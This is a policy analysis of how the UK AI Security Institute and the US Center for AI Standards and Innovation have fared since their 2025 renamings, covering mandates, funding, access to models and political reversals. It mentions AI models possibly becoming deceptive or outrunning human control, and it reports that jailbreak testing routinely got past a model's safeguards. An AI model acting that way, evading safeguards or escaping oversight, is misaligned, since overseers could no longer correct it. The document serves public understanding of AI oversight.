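# The political durability of government AI safety institutes since the 2025 renamings

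## What are AI safety institutes, and what would it mean for one to last?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Both still exist under new names. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the initials AISI. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Because the official names have changed, "the UK institute" and "the US center" are more stable labels.

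In 2023, the companies that built the strongest AI models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, gave this as a reason to create such a body. It also argued that some tests, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon, require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

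### How the two bodies began

The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. "Frontier" is the usual word for the most capable models of the day. The Taskforce had three jobs: to research and test the safety of these models, to find uses for AI in public services, and to build up the country's own AI capabilities. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the Taskforce became that institute on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit, which governments and AI companies attended at Bletchley Park. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on, as did its researchers and advisory board. The institute took on only the safety work, while the other two jobs stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

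UK ministers gave the new body the mission of keeping the country from being surprised by rapid advances in AI. It would test models, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The tests would cover misuse (such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons), harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. The government said the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release a model.

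In Washington, the starting point was a long executive order instructing federal agencies on AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the secretary of commerce to work through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and set out procedures for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.

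Those instructions do not mention an institute. The US Department of Commerce added one itself days later, and its *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) presented the institute as a way to support the duties in the order. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, then picked Elizabeth Kelly as its first director (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

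### One test, from agreement to report

The best-documented early example of the institutes' work is their joint pre-deployment test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Government staff examined the model before Anthropic released it.

On 29 August 2024 the US center signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the center to receive the company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The center planned to work closely with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

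Anthropic then gave both bodies access to the new Sonnet for a limited period. They ran separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They also tested the previous Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview for comparison. A score means little without that comparison, because there is no agreed score at which a model counts as dangerous.

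NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four ways of testing. In the simplest, testers asked the model questions with known answers, and another model usually graded its responses. In agent tasks, they gave it software tools and a goal inside a virtual environment and let it act step by step until it succeeded or reached the step limit. Scientists also watched the model work and judged its abilities themselves. Finally, machine-learning experts tried to "jailbreak" it by wording requests so that it would answer questions it should refuse.

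The cyber results show how much such a test can settle. The US team set 40 publicly available hacking challenges, of which the new Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The UK team used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, a sensible precaution because a model may have seen public problems during training. On the "apprentice"-level challenges, the new Sonnet led 36% to 29%. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

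Other findings were firmer. On tasks where an agent has to improve another AI model, the new Sonnet averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%, where 100% matches the best improvement humans had achieved. On biology research questions, it mostly scored well below human experts, but it sometimes beat them when the US team gave it specialist software. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards on the version the US team tested, and the UK team could also routinely get past the model's safeguards. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

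Both bodies gave their findings to Anthropic before the company released the model on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after the memorandum. The arrangement gave neither government the power to hold the release back. Anthropic mentioned the joint testing in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The two bodies published their report on 19 November, four weeks after the release, as a summary and a long technical document. The technical document (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) included even the instructions for the automated grader of the safeguard tests. The UK institute did not publish its biology results. In December the two bodies published a similar joint report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), which covered three areas and left out safeguards.

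### Goodwill and ministerial decisions

All of this depended on companies choosing to take part. The memoranda of August 2024 were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's arrangement was even looser at first. Leading companies had pledged priority access to the Taskforce, but in the founding paper the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

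Executive order 14110 did impose one real obligation, requiring developers of models above a certain size to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security measures and the results of their own red-teaming. It did not require them to hand over models for testing, which would have been a much stronger duty. Congress had not filled the gap by June 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law that gave any agency broad authority over AI. A year later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to listen to the US center. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has raised a similar concern, asking ministers whether voluntary commitments are still enough.

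Companies had reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing and, probably, the hope of avoiding stricter rules. Those reasons can weaken, and a developer that falls out with a government or wants to release a model quickly can shorten the testing period or skip it.

The institutes' legal position was about as weak. Neither had a statutory footing, meaning an act of the legislature that fixes a body's existence and duties so that a minister alone cannot remove them. The UK institute was a directorate, or division, of a government department, and the AI Security Institute still describes itself that way on its website. Parliament did not vote on its creation. The government laid the founding paper before Parliament, and the same day the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to a Lords committee explaining the move to "a more permanent structure" (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI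 Taskforce Update*). When MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Donelan whether to expect an AI bill that session, the answer was no.

The US center had a more secure host, since NIST rests on acts of Congress, but the center itself had no such basis. A commerce secretary had created it, at a president's direction, to help carry out an executive order that any later president could revoke. A presidential memorandum later made it the government's main point of contact for voluntary testing and required it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, an advocacy piece from the Center for AI Policy, still complained that the US center lacked formal authorization from Congress.

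A body that needs no law can open quickly, and the British one went from announcement to launch in seven days. But whoever holds the office next can rename or redirect it just as quickly. Peter Kyle, by then the technology secretary, announced the UK institute's change of name in a speech in Munich and explained it to the chair of the Commons committee in a letter dated ten days later (Kyle, 2025). In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap the institute's home department. Responsibility for the institute would go to a new office around the prime minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. No act of Parliament governed the institute, so neither step required a new act to amend it.

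### Seven things that can last or fail

Durability here means how far an institute keeps seven things over time, each of which an outsider can check separately. Whether an institute has kept or changed its name is poor evidence of whether it has lasted.

| Part | What to ask | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the body still work as an identifiable unit? | Official notices, organisation charts |
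| Mandate | Which tasks and risks does the government assign to it? | Founding papers, orders, mission statements |
| Money | How much can it spend, and for how many years ahead? | Budgets and appropriations |
| Staff | How many people work there, and do the senior experts stay? | Headcounts, appointments, departures |
| Access to models | Do developers hand over new models before release, with enough time to test them? | Agreements, developers' own reports on their models |
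| Publication | Do the findings reach the public, and how soon? | Reports and their dates |
| Independence | Who chooses what to test, and who can change or block the findings? | Rules on clearance, dismissals, accounts from staff |

Independence is the hardest to assess. In 2023 the UK government promised tests free of commercial pressure, which is independence from the companies. A division of a ministry never had much formal independence from ministers. Ministers can still make a habit of leaving it alone, but there will be few documents to show whether they do. Publication is also hard to judge, because withheld results aren't necessarily a sign of interference. The UK institute withheld its biology findings in 2024, when nobody was accusing the government of interfering, and detailed results on weapons may well be better kept private. Neither body ever published everything, so the fair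 comparison is with what each used to publish.

An institute can keep its staff, budget and mandate but lose control over what it tests and publishes. Suppose a country has an institute with 80 staff that, in its first year, picks ten models, tests them and publishes ten reports. Then a new minister arrives who likes the institute, raises its budget and leaves its mandate alone. The staff stay, and developers keep sending their models. But in the second year the minister's office chooses the ten models to test, and every report goes to the minister, who releases none of them.

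Judged only by its staff and money, this institute is thriving. It has kept its existence and the next four items in the table, but has lost the last two. Its work still has some value, because the minister can read the reports and act on them. But if a report contains bad news about a company that the government favors, the minister can ignore the warning without anyone outside the minister's office knowing about it.

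### Two different threats

The minister in that example carried out a political reversal, which is a change of government, minister or policy that cuts, redirects or takes control of a body. A reversal can happen without an election and may not look hostile. A bigger budget that came with control over the findings would count as one, but a new name that left all seven parts unchanged would not.

The other threat comes from the technology. An AI system's architecture is its basic design, meaning the kinds of parts it has and how information moves between them. Most of today's language models are transformers, which cut text into small pieces, turn each piece into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates how much each piece should draw on the others, a step called attention. After the last layer, the model predicts the next piece. A change of architecture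 would mean replacing this design with one that works differently, not just making a transformer larger or training it on more data.

This could matter to an institute because its tests, its staff's skills and sometimes its legal definitions were developed for one kind of system. For example, executive order 14110 defined the models of most concern partly by their design, as having at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That definition would have excluded a dangerous system with fewer parameters. The British founding paper would cover a new design more easily, because it tied the institute's scope to whatever was most advanced at the time, plus any narrower system with high potential for harm. British officials still had present-day systems in mind, though. Their companion paper, summarized in Wiggin's *UK Department of Science, Innovation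 & Technology publishes papers on frontier AI* (2023), described frontier AI as based mainly on large language models.

Political reversals and a new AI architecture would affect different parts of the table, and at different speeds. A minister can quickly take away an institute's money, staff or independence without changing the models or the methods for testing them. A new architecture might make the tests less informative, but it would leave the budget and organisation chart unchanged, at least at first. There is more evidence about the political threat, because the institutes have had plenty of experience of politics since 2025, while the transformer has not yet been replaced. The question is whether political reversals are nonetheless the greater danger to the institutes.

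## What changed when the UK institute took the name AI Security Institute?

Peter Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of politicians and defence officials. Days earlier, governments had met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, whose organisers used "action" in the title where the Bletchley summit had used "safety". The two changes of wording may well have a common cause, but ministers did not claim one. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, mentions Paris only to date the speech, and Kyle did not mention it in the speech itself.

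Kyle explained the new name in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also linked the change to economic growth, arguing that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so the faster the government can keep the country safe, the faster people can benefit.

### What Kyle announced

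In Munich, Kyle described three lines of research: whether AI could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, how hackers could use it, and how it could undermine human control. He cited the institute's own findings that in 2024 models had for the first time matched people with PhDs on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that every model tested was vulnerable to attempts to get around its safeguards.

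The press release has a slightly different list, which names weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse but leaves out loss of control. Kyle had told his audience in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, but anyone who read only the press release could reasonably have thought the institute was giving up that subject. He returned to it in his letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, the Commons committee's chair. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of harm from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

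The announcement also brought the institute closer to the parts of government that deal with defence and crime:

- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.
- The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, on "dual-use" abilities, meaning scientific skills that serve both peaceful research and weapons.
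- It would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether "open" (anyone can download and run them) or "closed" (only the developer can). He had just reminded the audience how suddenly DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had appeared. He said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies.

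On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services and scientific research. A separate unit, Sovereign AI, had negotiated the agreement, but the government put both pieces of news in the same press release, which did little to reassure people who already thought the testers were too close to the companies.

### Bias and freedom of speech

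The part of the announcement that looks most like a cut concerned bias and freedom of speech, and the government worded it in three different ways. In the speech, Kyle used the present tense, saying that the institute's scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. The press release and the letter use the future tense, saying that the institute "will not focus" on these issues. The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the mildest version, a written statement to Parliament from the same day as the letter, which says that the team's work "doesn't centre on" these issues.

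A researcher at the institute could have read these sentences as a ban or as a description of what colleagues were already doing. Kyle preferred the second reading, telling Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. His account isn't quite right about bias. The founding paper had included it, so the government did narrow the written mandate.

This may have changed little in practice. The joint tests of late 2024 did not cover bias, so Kyle probably removed something that had never been a large part of the institute's best-known work.

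He also told Onwurah that his department was handling bias elsewhere. It ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and it worked on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and do what their makers promise. Seventeen months after he gave that answer, the next prime minister abolished the department. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the break-up, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), reassigns AI strategy, online safety, the institute itself and many other responsibilities, but does not mention the fairness work. Another body may have inherited that work, but moving a subject from an institute to a ministry does not protect it from politics.

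### Did the work stay the same?

In the press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". That cannot have been literally true, because he was announcing a new team, new partners and a new instruction. However, the earlier work mostly survived these additions.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | In the founding paper; biology tests in 2024 | Still on the government's list in October 2025 | Continued |
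| Cyberattacks | In the founding paper; hacking tests in 2024 | Published comparisons of open and closed models | Continued |
| Loss of human control | In the founding paper | A main subject of the directors' letter of November 2026 | Continued, with more prominence |
| Manipulation | In the founding paper | Large experiments on how AI persuades people | Continued |
| Crime | Part of general misuse | Own team, shared with the Home Office | Added |
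| Technical standards | Not among the main tasks | Proposals for international standards | Added |
| Bias | In the founding paper | Excluded by ministers | Reduced |

The persuasion research is the most relevant evidence on whether the institute gave up on harm to society. The AI Security Institute has published a study in *Science* that used large-scale experiments to find out what makes conversational AI persuasive. Persuasion can be a security issue, for instance when a foreign state tries to influence an election, but it also affects ordinary users who ask a chatbot for its view. An institute that had narrowed its interests to weapons and hackers would have had little reason to study it at such length.

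The institute published some results from its tests of open models, despite what Kyle had said about keeping them private. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a model with a given hacking ability. The institute may be withholding other results on foreign models.

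Ministers also kept loss of control in their descriptions of the institute, though in blander terms. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory powers. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, described the institute's subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records. On the question of powers, she said only that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

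A list of subjects can't show how many people work on each. An institute could keep a small group on loss of control while assigning most of its new recruits to cybercrime, and its public descriptions would look the same. But the evidence does show that the institute did not abandon safety work when it became a security institute.

### The argument over the name

"Security" usually means protection against someone who intends harm, such as a thief, a terrorist or a hostile state. "Safety" is broader and includes accidents, careless design and, in AI, a model that acts against its developer's wishes without any attacker involved. Under a strict definition of security, the institute would not study loss of control. The government avoided this restriction by referring to serious risks "with security implications", a phrase broad enough to cover a model that escapes human oversight. The phrase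 could also have covered some kinds of bias if ministers had wanted it to.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, responded to the renaming with a statement from its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. She was mainly worried about defence, and took the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for the armed forces and security services. She argued that these systems have their own weaknesses, which attackers can exploit, and that attackers can extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the prospect that the AI Security Institute might investigate this, but she feared that superficial checks would declare the systems fit for use too early, and she wanted the government to insulate evaluators from partnerships with industry.

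In her statement for AI Now, Khlaaf objected that scrutiny in the name of security might harm security. The statement does not mention bias or discrimination, though people often cite AI Now as having complained that the institute was abandoning its work on social harms.

Later evidence on Khlaaf's fears is mixed. The institute has not declared current models safe. Kyle said in his speech that their safeguards were insufficient, and the institute's directors told the prime minister much the same in November 2026. Her concern about industry has more support, because the institute still depends on companies for access to models and has since signed a further research agreement with Google DeepMind, a developer whose products it studies. These ties don't prove that its testing is lenient, but they are the opposite of the insulation Khlaaf asked for. On military use, the public record shows that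 the institute has cooperated with defence scientists on assessing risks. It does not show that the institute has approved systems for the armed forces, although such work might well be secret.

In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), a briefing for his proposed AI bill, Lord Chris Holmes called the change of name "not helpful". He listed it among the things that had damaged public confidence, along with a lack of clarity about AI safety and a lack of public involvement. His objection is fair, since a name shows people what a government cares about even if the staff carry on as before, but he gave no evidence that the public had noticed the change.

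The best argument for the new name is political. A body with "security" in its title has natural allies in the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, and few politicians want to be seen opposing national security. But bias and free speech divide the parties. Kyle's remark that the institute's scientists are not politicians, "nor should they be", reads like an attempt to keep them out of that dispute. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, defended the name more modestly in the press release, saying that the institute had focused on security from the start.

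Support for the institute has been broad. Westminster Brief records that in a January 2026 debate, a critic of the Labour government's record on AI regulation praised the institute for checking new technology without holding back innovation. When an MP asked Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, what the government was doing to make AI development responsible, he named the institute first. In November 2026 a Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, credited a Conservative predecessor, Rishi Sunak, with founding it.

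The new name doesn't seem to have been necessary for the institute's survival, though it may have improved relations with other departments in 2025. Sunak created the body as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour kept that name for seven months after winning power in 2024, so both main parties had already accepted an institute for AI safety. Concern about AI also grew in 2026, which would have helped a testing body with almost any name. When Burnham set out his plans for an international agreement in November 2026, he returned to the old word, speaking of AI safety throughout and offering the AI Security Institute's help in achieving it.

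### A new prime minister and a new parent

In its first three years the institute worked under three prime ministers (Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham) and three technology secretaries (Michelle Donelan, Kyle and Liz Kendall). The biggest disturbance came under Burnham. He took office on 20 July 2026, Kendall left the same day, and a day later the government confirmed that it was breaking up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). Technology companies complained that the reshuffle would distract officials for at least a year. An earlier merged business department had needed two years to work normally.

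According to the government's fact sheet, the institute's new parent is the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The core of that department, along with 10 Downing Street, is now part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The new office also has an AI Taskforce to lead on strategy. This is a different body from the 2023 taskforce that preceded the institute. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed the abolished department as its parent.

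Other parts of AI policy went to other departments. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) found that AI was the most fragmented area of technology policy after the changes, with the culture department overseeing the government's AI incubator and the business department overseeing AI adoption and emerging technologies. Burnham promoted Narayan to AI minister with the right to attend cabinet, but not as a full cabinet minister. Ball questioned how much of this work Narayan would control. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October.

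The move was closer to a promotion for the institute, which ended up near the prime minister while the rest of its old department went to ministries with many other concerns. The institute already had a personal link to the prime minister through Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reported that she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons at the end of September and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce.

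Being close to the prime minister lets the institute get a warning to the top in a day, but it also leaves the institute more exposed when a prime minister loses interest, wants a particular answer or leaves office. A ministry gives a technical body some protection, because only serious problems reach Downing Street. Burnham has so far supported the institute enthusiastically, so nobody knows how the arrangement would work under a hostile prime minister.

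### The autumn of 2026

The US government caused the most serious known interruption to the institute's work in this period. According to press reports cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked the leading companies in September to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. It had lost access because of the US request and because it had no legal right to the models, not because of any change British ministers had made to its mandate, budget or leadership.

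On 12 October the government announced a set of measures on AI risks. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan confirmed that the institute was now evaluating the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government. The rest was mainly about preparing for attacks and accidents:

- The government would extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its own computer systems.
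- The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could cause damage faster than officials are used to handling.
- Ministers would look at ways to identify and report near misses, and would consider covering loss of control in the cyber security bill then before Parliament.

Much of this committed the government only to making further plans, and the Cabinet Office called the measures first steps. But they show how far the meaning of "security" had broadened since Munich. Loss of control, which the February 2025 press release had not mentioned, now appeared in a government announcement about national defences.

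In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they had achieved little until the state employed inspectors who could enforce them. The comparison is a little awkward for his government, because the institute has more than a hundred experts, by Narayan's count, but no such laws to enforce. He instead gave it a larger role in shaping technical standards. That day the institute published guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models, as Daws (2026) reported for the trade press in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

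Eleven days later *The House*, a magazine about Parliament, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but described its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow louder. Companies let the institute see unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If ministers turned it into a regulator, it could demand access, but it might lose the informal cooperation that has made its tests possible. If they leave it as it is, the government's main source of AI expertise will keep finding problems it has no power to fix.

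In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the institute rely less on early access. They thought the institute had been highly effective, and suggested that it also help build up Britain's private testing industry and do more research on verification, the checking of developers' claims about how they have built and tested their systems. They acknowledged that supporting the testing industry would take the institute beyond security research and require a deliberate political decision. They also warned against spreading its technical staff too thinly. Popularity, as well as hostility, can cause a body to lose its original purpose, if ministers keep giving it new AI problems to handle.

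The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), then briefed Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. The next day he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the first passage, the directors said that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could come to build better AI with no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. In the second, they said they believed, though again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could on the present course outrun people's ability to oversee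 and control them.

The letter also said that today's safety techniques were significantly limited and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper also reported the directors as saying that the prospect of self-improvement had come much closer in recent months, but in Byrne's transcript that is Burnham's own comment between the two quotations.

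Burnham had the letter published that afternoon and expanded the institute's work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out plans for the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami and to make its expertise available to other countries. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The Budget had already put another £500 million into a package that included frontier AI testing. Burnham wanted other countries to accept several principles, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He told the MPs that these experts might work inside the companies.

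Within two years of losing "safety" from its name, the institute had warned the prime minister in writing that AI might escape human control, and the warning was public a day later. That counts in its favour on both publication and independence, but it was not a hard test, because Burnham had already promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and an alarming letter from his own experts helped him make the case. A finding that embarrassed the government, or a company it was courting, would be a better test of how freely the institute can speak.

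## What changed when the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation?

Donald Trump revoked executive order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to the presidency. The revocation is one line in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda.

Trump's order did not mention the US center, but it started two reviews that could have led to the center's closure. White House officials had to examine everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and undo it where appropriate. The national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to cancel. One of those memoranda, issued in 2024, had given the center most of its detailed assignments.

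The center lost less work to the revocation than one might expect. *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024), a set of slides by the agency's then director, lists five products that NIST had already delivered under order 14110, including guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models and free software for testing how AI systems respond to attacks. The more serious loss was the requirement that developers report their training plans and test results, which ended with the order. The center had been set up to support the order, so it now needed the new commerce secretary to see some other use for it.

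### Uncertainty before the renaming

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after a year in the job. She wrote in a farewell post that its future was bright, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), but the administration had not said what it planned to do with the institute.

The following week, the Paris AI summit took place without anyone from the center. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled the staff's trips, along with those of other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. The wider cancellations make it less likely that the White House meant to snub the center's staff in particular. But Vice President JD Vance, who led the delegation, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won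 by hand-wringing about safety". Observers in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) took this as a sign that the center's work would soon change, even if it escaped the layoffs then threatening its staff.

Not everyone in Washington was hostile to the institute. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing (Fortune, 2025). Republican congressman Jay Obernolte planned to reintroduce a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Some members of both parties had supported a name change before Trump returned to office.

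In March, NIST sent new instructions to the outside scientists who work with the center. EMEA Tribune's reprint of a WIRED article, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, compared them with the old ones. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and had also deleted work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from. It instead asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", and asked one working group for testing tools that would expand America's position in AI worldwide. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, pointed out that the phrase about bias echoed an executive order from late January.

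These instructions were for outside partners, not the center's own testers, and WIRED could not tell whether they would change much of the research. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit research group working with the center, said the changes came more or less straight from the White House. She wasn't surprised that the center had to rewrite its plans to survive. If she was right, NIST dropped some terms to save the rest of the work. But it also gave up part of its original work on AI-generated content, because the US Department of Commerce's founding announcement had listed standards for authenticating such content among the institute's tasks.

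The center's name nearly included the word "safety". On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the change would come within days. One of its two sources had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the body kept largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. Five days later, Lutnick announced a different name. Nobody has publicly explained the switch, but if the sources were right, officials dropped "safety" very late, after deciding to keep most of the institute's work.

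### Lutnick's six tasks

Lutnick opened his announcement of 3 June by complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd because the center had never regulated anyone and had tested companies' unreleased models only with their consent.

The rest of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is more practical. It makes the center industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, and gives it six tasks:

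- Work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. These tests should focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.
- Assess what American and adversaries' systems can do, how widely people use foreign systems, and how the international competition stands.
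- Look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden features that an attacker can use later.
- Develop and run tests with other parts of government, among them the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help the United States dominate international standards.

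The center stayed inside NIST, as the agency's acting director told its advisory committee a week later (Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*).

Three documents describe what the center was supposed to do before it was renamed: the 2023 founding announcement, Locascio's summary of the 2024 memorandum, and NIST's May 2024 *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, which sets out three goals.

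| Task | Old mandate | June 2025 statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Included | Included, for "demonstrable" risks | Kept |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Signed with Anthropic and OpenAI | Included, and extended to private evaluators | Kept |
| Main contact for industry on testing | Included | Included | Kept |
| Guidelines and standards | For safety, security and testing | For security, plus voluntary industry standards | Kept, without "safety" |
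| Testing with other agencies | Nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber tests | Included, with a long list of agencies | Kept |
| Comparing American and adversaries' systems | Not listed | Included | New |
| Searching adversaries' systems for backdoors and influence | Not listed | Included | New |
| Opposing foreign regulation | Not listed | Included | New |
| Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Included | Not listed | Dropped |
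| Advancing the science of AI safety | First of the three goals | Not listed | Dropped |
| Coordination with allied institutes | Included | Not listed | Dropped on paper |

Lutnick left the dropped tasks out of his statement but did not ban them. The center later tested another Chinese model jointly with the UK institute, so at least some cooperation with allies continued even though the statement did not mention it.

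The word "demonstrable" in Lutnick's sentence could matter more than any omission. Under Biden, the center was also supposed to find out whether models might become deceptive and dangerous as they advanced. A tester can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack by giving it a target, but loss of human control is much harder to demonstrate in advance. A cautious official could read the sentence as a reason not to work on that risk. The staff still had some room to study other risks, since the words "such as" made the three he named only examples.

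Unlike the center's other tasks, the new task of opposing foreign regulation is diplomacy on behalf of the industry whose products the center tests. Measuring what a model can do is technical work, and both supporters and critics of regulation can use the results.

### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the administration gave the center a much longer list of tasks. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Seventeen of them name the center, including one that appears twice.

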